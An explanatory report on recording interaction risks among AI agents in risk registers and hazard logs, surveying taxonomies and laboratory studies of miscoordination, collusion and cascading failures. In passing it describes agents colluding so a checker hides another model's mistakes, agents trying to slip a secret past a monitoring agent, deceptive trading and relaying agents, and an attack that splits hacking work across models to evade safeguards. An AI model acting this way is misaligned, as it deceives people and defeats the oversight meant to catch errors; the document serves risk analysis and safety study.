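# Recording risks from interacting AI agents that no single model's risk register covers

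## What is a risk register, and what does owning a risk mean?

A risk register is a record that an organisation keeps of the risks it has identified. Each entry describes something that might go wrong, its estimated likelihood and severity, what the organisation is doing about it, and the person or body accountable for it. Companies, hospitals, railways and government departments keep registers, often as a simple spreadsheet.

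Many organisations now also run AI agents, software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal with limited human direction. When agents from different organisations interact, some harms depend on how the agents affect each other, and nobody would find them by examining each agent alone. For example, the agents may fail to coordinate, push prices up without any agreement, or pass on a fault. These harms are called interaction risks. A risk register normally covers one model, product or company, so an interaction risk may have no entry in any register and no one responsible for it.

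### The fields of a register

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a fairly typical risk register template with twelve fields in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The template is designed for cybersecurity, but its fields also apply to most other risks. The right-hand column below shows an invented entry for a hospital group that uses an AI agent to order medicines.

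| Field | What it holds | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for referring to the entry | 14 |
| Priority | A rank, or a level such as high or low | Moderate |
| Description | A short scenario, from cause to consequence | The agent misreads a pack size and orders 100 times too much; the surplus expires |
| Category | A theme for grouping similar entries | Purchasing errors |
| Likelihood | The chance of the scenario before any new response | 5% a year |
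| Impact | The consequence if it happens | £400,000 |
| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined | £20,000 a year |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | The estimated cost of the response | £6,000 a year |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | A pharmacist approves every order above £5,000 |
| Risk owner | The party who answers for the risk | Director of pharmacy |
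| Status | Where things stand | Approval rule in force |

The usefulness of an entry depends largely on its description. Quinn and colleagues point out that "I'm worried about floods" gives an analyst nothing to assess. They instead describe a chain of events: a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre and damages critical file servers, and the business loses revenue. Someone can then estimate the likelihood of each link and look for a place to break the chain, but only if someone has thought of that chain and recorded it.

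In its simplest form, exposure is the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 5% chance each year of losing £400,000 is an exposure of £20,000 a year. Many organisations use words such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers. Others plot the chance of losing more than a given sum. In a made-up example from NIST, an organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more each year.

A control is a measure that changes the likelihood or impact of a risk. The pharmacist's approval is a preventative control. An alert for unusually large orders would be a detective control, and a supplier's promise to take back unopened boxes would be a corrective one, because it reduces the loss afterwards. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. If approval cuts the chance of a hundredfold order from 5% to 1%, the residual exposure is £4,000 a year, and the hospital group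 must decide whether to accept that. NIST's basic template has no column for residual risk, but organisations can add one.

### Hazard logs

Safety engineers keep a similar record called a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military equipment projects, describes a continually updated record of the hazards, accident sequences and accidents associated with a system. A hazard log starts from a piece of equipment or a service and the ways it could hurt someone, while a company's risk register starts from the company's objectives. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the vocabulary that accompanies the international standard ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes both a late product launch and an unexpected gain.

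ISO defines a hazard broadly, as a "source of potential harm". Engineers often need a narrower definition. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. It warns against confusing hazards with their causes, such as brake failure or a distracted operator. Two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum safe distance is a hazard, even if they don't collide. In the hospital example, the hazard might be a ward without enough of an essential medicine. An agent that misreads a pack size could cause that shortage, as could a strike at the factory.

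One hazard can have many causes, and one control can act on several hazards, so the Ministry of Defence wants its logs to show these links. Engineers never delete an entry. They close it and record why, partly because the log supports the argument that the equipment is safe to use and could come up in legal proceedings. Only an administrator can edit the log, but other staff can read it. A company's register is usually less strict, and NIST's template shows risks as they stand at a single moment.

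In practice, the terms "risk register" and "hazard log" overlap. Under NZTA's *risk register* guidance, from New Zealand's transport agency, railway operators list each hazard in the first column of a "risk register". The CAA's *Hazard Log Template*, from the UK's civil aviation regulator, has columns for existing measures, the current level of risk, further measures, the revised level of risk, and who will act by when. A corporate risk manager would recognise nearly all of these columns. What the spreadsheet covers and who can act on it matter more than its title.

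### Owning a risk

ISO defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". The owner must answer for what happens (accountability) and be able to change it (authority), by spending money, rewriting a procedure or switching something off. A director of pharmacy who takes the blame for bad orders but cannot change the agent's spending limit does not own the risk in ISO's sense, even if the register lists them as the owner.

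That gap is easy to create by accident. Quinn and colleagues describe the owner as the party "responsible and accountable" for the risk and do not mention authority. They distinguish the owner from the risk manager, who runs and monitors the response, and from the "action owners", who carry out specific tasks.

The UK Ministry of Defence instead assigns an owner to each control, because a hazard usually has several controls managed by different parties. For example, the main contractor owns a design change, the training authority owns a topic in a course, and the user owns an operating procedure. No one below the overall delegated authority owns the whole hazard. This approach looks like a better fit for risks that several parties can each partly reduce, although it still assumes one authority above them all.

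People often confuse owning a risk with causing it, being able to reduce it, being liable for it, or keeping its record. Suppose the hospital's agent starts over-ordering after the developer of its underlying model releases a new version that handles pack sizes badly. The developer caused at least part of the problem. The hospital group can probably reduce the risk most cheaply, by requiring the pharmacist's approval. Who pays for the expired medicine will depend on contracts, insurance and the courts. A compliance officer, who has no power over any of this, keeps the register up to date.

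Tracing the cause of a failure can itself be difficult. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, treats it as a separate practice called attribution. Attribution depends mostly on good records when there is only one agent, but with several, investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions after the fact, and some outcomes have no single fault. The report therefore covers separately, for each failure, who is in a position to act.

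The party liable for a risk can also have little control over it. "Transfer", one of the four responses in NIST's template, means sharing part of the consequences with another party, for instance by buying insurance. Quinn and colleagues note that this shifts only some of the financial loss and none of the loss of customers' trust. An insurer that agrees to pay for spoiled medicine still has no control over how the hospital orders it.

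A contractor, the Ministry of Defence or an outside firm may maintain a British military hazard log, and the log may pass from one to another as a project moves from development into service. The new keeper does not automatically gain the power to fix the hazards in the log.

### Where a register stops

For every risk register, someone decides which equipment, which company and which kinds of harm it covers, and risks outside that boundary can't appear in it. The Ministry of Defence's engineers, for example, define the system and its boundaries before they open the log.

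Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, uses an automatic door to show that the hazards engineers identify depend on where they draw the system boundary. If they consider the door alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. If they consider the door as part of a building, its failure to open during a fire is also a hazard. If the same door is on a train, they also have to worry about it opening between stations.

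Leveson advises drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers can control. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a toxic release, but they cannot control the wind or stop people from building houses nearby. It therefore makes sense for them to define the hazard as the release and treat the wind and the houses as part of the environment. This is fair to the designers, but it leaves the location of the houses out of the plant's analysis. That location will get attention only if someone, such as a local planning authority, looks at the larger system. Leveson argues that someone should, because a wider boundary includes more hazards and more ways to deal with them, such as zoning laws and evacuation plans.

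A company's risk register usually covers only the company itself. In NIST's scheme, staff keep registers for individual systems, combine them into one for each organisation, and finally combine those into one for the whole "enterprise". The US Department of Commerce, which includes the weather service and the Census Bureau, is one such enterprise. Managers judge impact by its effect on the enterprise's own mission, finances and reputation, so an injury to an outsider counts mainly because of its consequences for the enterprise, such as a lawsuit or lost customers.

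ISO's *Risk management* (2022), the published version of its vocabulary, likewise concerns the management of "risks faced by organizations". The 2021 draft's definition of an organisation includes a combination of companies, authorities or charities, so a group of firms could in principle keep a shared register, though they would first have to set up a joint body with its own objectives and responsibilities.

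A careful risk assessment names who is responsible for the risks it excludes. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* covers guidance for software that supports clinical decisions. It excludes the risks of building and deploying the software and assigns them to the manufacturers and to the healthcare organisations that use the products. Each group has its own clinical safety standard, and both standards have a basis in law, according to the *UK Core Hazard Log*, another health service record. Military projects have a similar rule. Engineers who find a hazard that belongs to another project tell the person in charge of that project and record in their own log that they did so. These arrangements work when the party responsible for the excluded risk is known.

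Proposed AI hazard logs also have limited scope. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the maker of an AI system publish a "system card" with a hazard log and a list of the problems it has fixed. That list would cover only the components named on the card. In the paper's worked example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous advice by framing their questions as talk about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard a number, strengthens a filter and publishes a new version of the card. The scheme suits a fault that one company can find and repair, but the card would not normally include another company's agent as a component.

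### AI agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. Reid and colleagues divide a typical agent into a language model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" that supplies tools and memory. Different companies may provide these parts, so an agent usually has a chain of parties behind it.

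The developer trains the general-purpose model. The deployer puts an agent to use, as the hospital group does when it lets one order medicines. A specialist supplier may come between them, selling finished agents to deployers with no technical staff. The platform operator runs the marketplace, exchange, protocol or tool registry through which agents reach each other. The user, perhaps the pharmacist who asks for more antibiotics, is at the end of the chain. One company can fill several of these roles, and each party sees a different part of what happens. Some parties keep no register at all. For example, a consumer can use an agent on a shop's website without any risk review.

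Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, even if no one designed them to work together. They might be connected by direct messages, or only by a shared calendar or file. A company can govern the links between its own agents as it chooses. It relies on contracts or a platform's terms for links to other companies' agents, and may have nothing to rely on for links to strangers' agents on the open web.

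Deliberate arrangements of this kind were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits, and that companies rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose. The consultations were not a representative survey, and the researchers expect agents from different organisations to interact more as the technology spreads.

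The hospital group is an example of how such dealings could go wrong. Its agent has instructions to hold ten days' supply of every medicine, plus enough to cover the wholesaler's quoted delivery time. The wholesaler's agent quotes longer delivery times as stock runs down. One week, demand for an antibiotic rises slightly. The hospital's agent orders more, which lowers the wholesaler's stock, so the wholesaler's agent quotes a longer delivery time and the hospital's agent orders more again. Both agents are working as specified, and the pharmacist approves each order because it is reasonable given the delivery time shown. After a few rounds, most of the local supply is in the hospital group's storeroom, and a patient at a small clinic across town cannot get the drug. The hospital group's register has an entry for shortages on its own wards, and the wholesaler's has entries for missed contracts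 and unpaid invoices, but neither mentions the clinic or its patients.

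## Which risks arise only when AI agents interact?

The antibiotic shortage in the hospital example required two agents. If the wholesaler had quoted a fixed delivery time, the hospital's agent would have ordered slightly more and then stopped. The pack-size error involved only the hospital's agent, which would have ordered too much from any seller.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses roughly the same boundary. It excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, but includes some risks that exist with one agent and become much harder to manage, or change in kind, with several. The "only" in this section's title is therefore slightly too strong for parts of the report's list, such as security.

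### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure by asking whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Two self-driving cars may both try to clear the road for an ambulance, but if one pulls over to the left and the other to the right, they can block the ambulance. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so each car might pass a driving test in its own country.

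Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. This broad definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing. A milder example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants do this, restaurants will be fully booked but half empty.

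In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as when two sellers' agents keep prices high at the buyers' expense. Collusion is tacit if the agents do this without communicating. Collusion can also defeat safety measures. For example, some developers use one AI model to check another's work, which fails if the checker helps the other model hide its mistakes.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem over time, because more capable agents should communicate better. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because more capable agents may also be better at pursuing clashing goals or a shared interest in high prices.

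Some cases don't fit any of the three failures well. The hospital's and wholesaler's goals differ, which suggests conflict, but their agents worked together without trouble, and the clinic that suffered wasn't involved. Another example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes amid rapid automated trading. Hammond and colleagues don't list it under any of the three. They recognise that some harms come from agents' weaknesses rather than their goals, and cover these in a separate list of seven "risk factors".

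### Seven risk factors

| Risk factor | Definition | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, and may have reason to hide them | In an experiment, a trading agent learned to distort a financial benchmark and so mislead other traders |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections can change how the whole group behaves | A news article loses accuracy as one model after another rewrites it |
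| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour some behaviours over others | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, and end up with deceptive ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other can set off runaway loops or unpredictable swings | In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or make promises too rigid to undo | The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee nuclear retaliation if it lost its leaders, with little chance of stopping a mistaken launch |
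| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals together produce a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of connected agents create new ways to attack | An attacker gives the difficult parts of a hacking task to a capable model and the objectionable parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards |

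Simple agents can create a runaway loop. Suppose one bookseller's program always sets its price 1% below a rival's, and the rival's program always charges 25% more than the first seller, perhaps because the rival has better reviews. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book would pass $24 million in the 62nd round. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

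The evidence for the seven factors is uneven. The hacking example comes from experiments by Jones and colleagues in 2024, in which individual models succeeded in producing code with security holes less than 3% of the time, while a combination of two succeeded 43% of the time. Emergent agency has much less support. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents and describe their discussion of it as speculative.

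### Why a factor makes a poor register entry

The factors are mechanisms that can lead to failures, and several may contribute to one incident. For example, a conflict might begin because one agent hides information, escalate because each agent reacts to the other, and continue because neither can make a promise the other believes. Hammond and colleagues warn that their list is not exhaustive and that its items overlap.

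A factor also differs from a harm, because it can be present without causing one. Nearly every sale involves an information asymmetry, usually without serious harm. Some factors can be useful. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can make deals that would otherwise fall through, although it can also make more credible threats. An entry that reads only "network effects" has the same problem as the vague worry about floods in NIST's guidance. Nobody can estimate its likelihood or cost, or name a person who could fix it.

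A factor is more useful as part of a risk's description, where it can explain how one event leads to the next. For the antibiotic shortage, the description might read: "The wholesaler's agent quotes longer delivery times as stock falls. The hospital's agent responds by ordering more, so stock falls further. Smaller buyers cannot get the drug." This loop of falling stock and rising orders is an example of destabilising dynamics. An information asymmetry also contributes, because neither company knows the other's rule. A reader can see possible controls from this description, such as a cap on orders when stock is low.

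Miscoordination, conflict and collusion would fit better in the register's category column, where they could help people find similar entries.

### Two other lists

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) relies more on scenarios. The researchers, from Fraunhofer FOKUS in Germany, focus on risks that could seriously damage a whole system or a large part of society. They consider the work of Hammond and colleagues the closest to their own.

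They draw their scenarios in a diagram language they call Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for predictable software, less predictable software and people, and different lines for passing on information, communicating in both directions and influencing each other only through their surroundings. Process diagrams show events over time, with individual actions at the bottom, group effects above them and dashed arrows for feedback. In a diagram of the antibiotic shortage, a dashed arrow would run from the longer delivery time back to the hospital's next order. A list of the two agents would not show that loop. The language has no formal semantics yet, so nobody can calculate from a diagram whether a loop will run out of control.

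In one scenario, agents on an electricity grid manage household appliances, trade power and help to balance supply. A favourable forecast leads some trading agents to buy. The price rises, trend-following agents buy too, and trade press reports of the rise set off more buying until the bubble bursts. Other agents bet against the trend or plant false signals to exploit the followers, which makes prices even harder to predict. The agents also develop a compressed code to coordinate efficiently, but the grid's operators can't read it. The operators may not notice when a fault or an attacker disrupts the code, and a local failure could grow into a blackout.

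In the other scenario, a government agent wrongly labels a welfare applicant as high-risk, partly because of where they live. Agents in other departments pick up the label, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation even though the agents share training data and methods. Officials inspect the neighbourhood more often, find more violations and conclude that they were right. Applicants' own agents learn to withhold information, which also looks suspicious.

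Darius and colleagues base much of this on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. They knew of no multi-agent system in use in welfare. Both scenarios combine findings from separate studies, so they show how a chain of events could happen but not how likely it is.

Darius and colleagues collect 17 risks from the scenarios and earlier research and sort them into seven groups: communication, start-up, limit, exit, coalition-building, resource management and "complexification". Many of the risks also appear in the earlier taxonomy, but Darius and colleagues give more attention to timing. Start-up risks involve early mistakes that become entrenched, while limit risks involve a system that gradually settles into a harmful pattern. The exit group is also new and covers agents that stop trusting a system and leave, which may cause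 it to collapse. However, the list mixes causes with consequences. "Strong coupling" is a reason errors spread, while "discriminatory resource allocation" is a harm to particular people. Anyone using the list to write a register would have to separate the two.

The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers the whole subject in one entry, 7.6, "Multi-agent risks". The repository combines 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 categories (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The entry attributes conflict and collusion to agents' incentives, and cascading failures, selection pressures, security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust to the structure of the system. This is close to a one-sentence version of the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, although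 it does not name miscoordination. The entry helps people find research, but it would not work as a line in a company's register because no single likelihood or owner could suit both a pair of colluding sellers and a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent.

### Where the fault lies

These researchers were not trying to design a register. For keeping records, it is more useful to ask where the fault lies. One agent may have a fault that spreads, many agents may share a fault, or there may be no faulty agent.

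A cascading failure happens when a fault spreads from one agent to others. Suppose the wholesaler's agent treats the hospital's pack-size error as real demand and passes the order to the manufacturer, whose agent delays production of another drug to make room. The hospital group's entry for the error covers the expired stock but leaves out patients elsewhere who need the delayed drug. An attacker could also start a cascade by planting an instruction that each agent passes to the next. Either way, the harm has a starting point, so in principle an investigator can trace it and someone can repair the fault. To see how far the harm might spread, the hospital group would need to know who relies on its agent's orders.

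A fault that many agents share causes a common-cause failure. Hammond and colleagues think many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, because the best models are expensive to train. They note, however, that some newer developers have built good ones more cheaply. Suppose ten hospitals each record a 1% chance a year that their agent will fail to order an essential drug. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten agents run on the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance is 1%.

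The ten registers look identical in both cases. The average number of failures is also the same, at one every ten years, but a shared fault makes them all happen at once. A wholesaler could probably make an emergency delivery to one hospital, but perhaps not to ten.

This is an interaction risk even though these ten agents never deal with one another directly, because the hospitals draw on the same emergency stock and each failure leaves less for the others. Trading agents can cause a similar problem if they all follow the same signal and sell at the same moment. A test of one agent might find the fault, but it wouldn't show how many other agents have it.

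A no-fault harm occurs even though every agent works as its owner specified. The antibiotic shortage and the overbooked restaurants are both examples. Darius and colleagues call this a "lack of system-level safety". They cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who found two ways for safe components to form an unsafe system. The components may interact in ways that nobody anticipated, or they may behave unexpectedly along connections that everyone knew about. The antibiotic shortage is the second kind, since both companies knew that their agents exchanged orders and delivery times.

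Hammond and colleagues argue that AI agents can cause harm together even when each is aligned, meaning that it acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves. For example, an agent that serves a hospital well and another that serves a wholesaler well could still leave a clinic without medicine.

No-fault harms are probably the hardest to record, because there is no defect for an engineer to report. The hospital's ordering rule would have been sensible with a wholesaler whose delivery times did not depend on its stock, so the rule alone does not show that the hospital's agent was faulty. The hospital group may well change the rule after a shortage, but it would have little reason to change it earlier unless somebody looked at both agents together.

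Some incidents combine these problems. In the welfare scenario, one agent's mistake spreads to other departments, which have a harder time noticing it because they share data and methods. Correcting the original label would not fix those shared weaknesses, so a useful record would mention both the weaknesses and the mistake that spread.

### Interaction as a catalyst

One objection is that interaction only makes other risks more likely or more severe. Companies already list fraud, cyberattacks and supply shortages in their risk registers, so a separate entry for multi-agent risk might count the same harm twice.

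All seven risk factors are mechanisms. Darius and colleagues describe three of their 17 risks as "meta-risks" that cause no harm by themselves but turn simpler risks into more complex ones. Saeri and colleagues note that some risks in the AI Risk Repository could belong in two categories, but its creators put each one only in the most relevant category. When an attacker combines two models to write malicious code, the harm is a cyberattack, and a company could reasonably record it as one.

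One way to test the objection is to ask what harm would remain if the agents could not interact. In a cascading failure, a misread pack size would still waste money, so interaction is largely a catalyst. The same is mostly true of a shared fault, since each hospital's agent would still fail to order the drug. But a no-fault harm would disappear. The hospital's agent would not hoard antibiotics if the delivery time were fixed, and a single seller's agent would have nobody to collude with.

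A shortage is a familiar harm, but shortages with different causes need separate entries when they need different controls. Companies record fires and floods separately for this reason, even though both can destroy a data centre. Holding more stock of the antibiotic is a sensible precaution against a strike at the factory, but it would make the loop between the two agents worse.

A risk needs its own entry when the interaction between agents creates the harm. If interaction only amplifies a fault that is already in the register, the existing entry may be enough, provided someone revises its likelihood and impact to include the effects on other organisations.

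## What is known about miscoordination and cascading failures?

A risk register entry for an interaction risk must include an estimate of its likelihood. Most of the evidence for such estimates comes from laboratory simulations in which one research team designed every agent. The main exception is Moltbook, a social network where agents belonging to thousands of people read one another's posts in early 2026.

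### Misunderstandings between agents

Recent studies show more about how groups of agents fail than about how often they do. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the communication failures that arise when language models discuss a problem over several rounds. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it helps researchers trace how an error spread but can't show what share of discussions go wrong.

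The best-known statistic in this field has a similar limit. Cemri and colleagues (2025) listed 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. They attributed about one in three failures to "inter-agent misalignment", meaning that agents lost track of each other's roles, knowledge or intentions, and the rest to the design of the system or poor checking of results. *ToMAS* (2026), a later benchmark paper, reports that the list is based on 1,642 annotated records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks for running such teams.

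The one-in-three figure is a share of failures, so if a team fails at 30% of its tasks, misalignment between agents would account for failures in about 10% of all tasks. The figure doesn't describe agents from different companies, because the agents in each framework worked as a single team in a laboratory. They also ran on models that predate those of 2026.

*ToMAS* treats coordination, rather than the models' ability, as the likely weak point. It cites evidence that a simpler design usually does better than a team of agents on the same budget, and that agents can exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine the information each one has. A company worried about miscoordination among its own agents could therefore use fewer of them, but the hospital group does not have that option with the wholesaler's agent.

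Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran laboratory experiments on 15 risks. For each, they fixed the task, the agents' roles and a test for failure, then changed one feature of the set-up, such as who could see which messages. They usually ran each version three to ten times, using models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Not every feared behaviour appeared. For example, two agents running on GPT-4o-mini failed in all ten attempts to get a secret number past a monitoring agent.

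One of these experiments suggests that testing agents individually may not be enough. On its own, GPT-4o asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. But when Huang and colleagues used it for every role in a travel-booking team and a share-trading team, the agent that received the user's request did not ask for clarification in any of the 12 runs. It chose a "Springfield" without checking which one the user meant, and turned a request for an unspecified trade into an order to buy.

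The other agents may not be the cause, since a model asked to produce an itinerary, as the planner was, might skip the question even when working alone. Huang and colleagues did not tell the agents to ask, so a clear instruction might solve much of the problem. Still, a company that tested only the bare model would have missed the problem.

Facts also changed as agents passed them on. In another experiment, one agent interpreted a technical report about a product, a second turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a third polished the text. The second and third agents saw only what the previous agent had written. GPT-5 then scored the final advertisement against the report from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). Average scores for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score between 4 and 6 meant that the advertisement left out important limits, such as by calling a device "beach-ready"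 when it was waterproof only in a pool.

Agents that relay medicine orders would probably do better than agents that relay advertising, which invites exaggeration. Companies can also avoid most of the problem by giving every agent the original text. Reid and colleagues found in industry consultations that firms with several agents working in stages typically passed on the whole original context, which left little room for miscommunication. Huang and colleagues object that this makes the system slower and more expensive to run. It may also be harder to do between companies that don't want to share everything.

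Agents sometimes left essential work undone. In each of 18 runs, three agents had five rounds to divide three tasks among themselves. They failed in nine runs, including all three in which two of the tasks paid badly for the time they took, even though the agents had been told that the project would fail if any task remained unassigned. In those three runs, each agent held back, hoping another would take the badly paid work.

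A mediator may help with this sort of deadlock. Huang and colleagues had three agents plan a festival while representing communities with incompatible customs. Without mediation, only one of three runs reached the score that counted as agreement, and only intermittently. All three runs reached it when a fourth agent proposed compromises. However, the fourth agent also awarded the scores, so it was partly grading the results of its own proposals.

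### Wrong majorities and false authorities

Agents can also agree too easily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) describes a forecasting exercise in which a correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised each other's answers. In another, agents working in sequence arrived at a confident probability because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual laboratory cases, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

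Huang and colleagues tested whether a group of AI agents would accept a false news story as true. Seven agents quickly searched popular sources, three checked specialist sources, and another gave the final verdict. That last agent wrongly judged the story true in six of ten runs.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the final agent gave in to a false majority, but in four of the six wrong runs, more agents had judged the story false than true. The final agent may instead have given too much weight to the popularity and apparent authority of the sources. The choice of control depends on which explanation is right. Adding fact-checking agents would help against a false majority, but might do little if the final agent trusts a famous news outlet more than it trusts them.

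Their second experiment is better evidence of conformity. Ten agents debated how to fix a faulty phone, and a moderator made the final choice. When seven of the ten favoured the wrong repair, the moderator chose it in six of eight runs, including all four in which its instructions had initially given it the right answer. When seven favoured the right repair, the moderator chose a wrong one in one of eight runs.

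As in the welfare scenario, a majority adds little evidence if its members share data or methods.

An agent presented as an expert had an even larger effect. Five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second recommended the correct treatment under clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended the wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the last two agents had no special information about the doctor. It was wrong in all ten when their instructions emphasised the doctor's experience, even though those instructions also warned that experts can be mistaken.

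Both versions used the same model, case and bad advice. A likelihood estimate for this risk could therefore go out of date when someone edits a sentence of an agent's instructions. If that agent belongs to another company, the person who maintains the register may never hear about the edit.

### Competition for a shared resource

Agents with different goals can damage something they all depend on. Huang and colleagues gave five agents a shared server that could supply 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent could request two to eight units. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20 ÷ total request)². If all five agents requested four units, each would get four, but if they all requested eight, each would get only 8 × (20 ÷ 40)² = 2.

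The agents received a report on these cuts after every round, but some still refused to ask for less. Huang and colleagues told the agents to put the system's needs first, which reduced the waste but did not end it. They concluded that instructions alone are not enough and that such systems may need firm limits or better ways to coordinate.

In a related experiment, three agents competed for a processor. Together they needed 30 hours, but only 20 were available at the low price. After finishing a stage of work, an agent could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second, sometimes writing that it wanted an ally. It never helped the second. When the move was free, the first and third agents tended to finish within budget while the second could not. A fee of $80 per move made the alliance temporary and reduced these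 failures. The agent that loses out could not set this fee itself and would depend on whoever runs the queue to do so.

Huang and colleagues also report deception between two drones exploring a grid, where one drone relayed the value of each square to the other. The relaying drone gave at least one false value in each of the eight runs, and on average 56% of its values were wrong. The researchers interpret this as a strategy for keeping the best squares. The motive is unclear, however, because in the example they print, the relaying drone ends up with the less valuable square in every round, unless the column labels are swapped.

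Research on shared resources began earlier, with a simulation called GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced it with three scenarios, including a lake where agents catch fish. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents, each running on its own copy of the same model. Their goal is to take as much as they can while making the resource last.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of a month doubles, up to a maximum of 100. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers only to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. The agents empty the lake in the third month, even though two extra tonnes look harmless to each of them.

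In the 2024 experiments, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the best succeeded in less than 54% of simulations. Communication between the agents was important to success. Agents also did better when reminded what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. A greedy newcomer made the shares less equal and sometimes caused cooperation to collapse.

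The 54% figure comes from laboratory agents built on models from 2024. Researchers still use GovSim, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which is about agents that govern themselves. Only the strongest models succeeded at all in 2024, so newer ones may well do better. However, Hammond and colleagues were more hopeful that greater ability would reduce miscoordination than conflict.

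A more capable model may also be less predictable in a fixed role. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which a packing agent lost points whenever it had nothing to pack. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash took over some of its partner's work in nine of ten runs, while one running on the weaker GPT-4o-mini always stayed in its role. This might be useful in a real warehouse but could be dangerous where a company separates two jobs so that one can check the other.

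### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies might hope to avoid shared failures by choosing different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. They checked whether two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

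When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, tended to agree more. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

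More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for models coming from the same company and sharing other features. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make them together. The test covers models available by early 2025, so it doesn't show whether this is true of the newest ones.

Errors in the answer key may explain some of the agreement. If the official answer is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong, which would also make accurate models look more alike. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. Agreement of this second kind would still be a problem for a company that relies on two models to catch each other's mistakes.

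Kim and colleagues found that when one model marked another's answers, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A second AI agent is therefore a weaker control than it appears if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

They also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms' choices were independent, 0.75^20 of applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and human recruiters might have rejected them too, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

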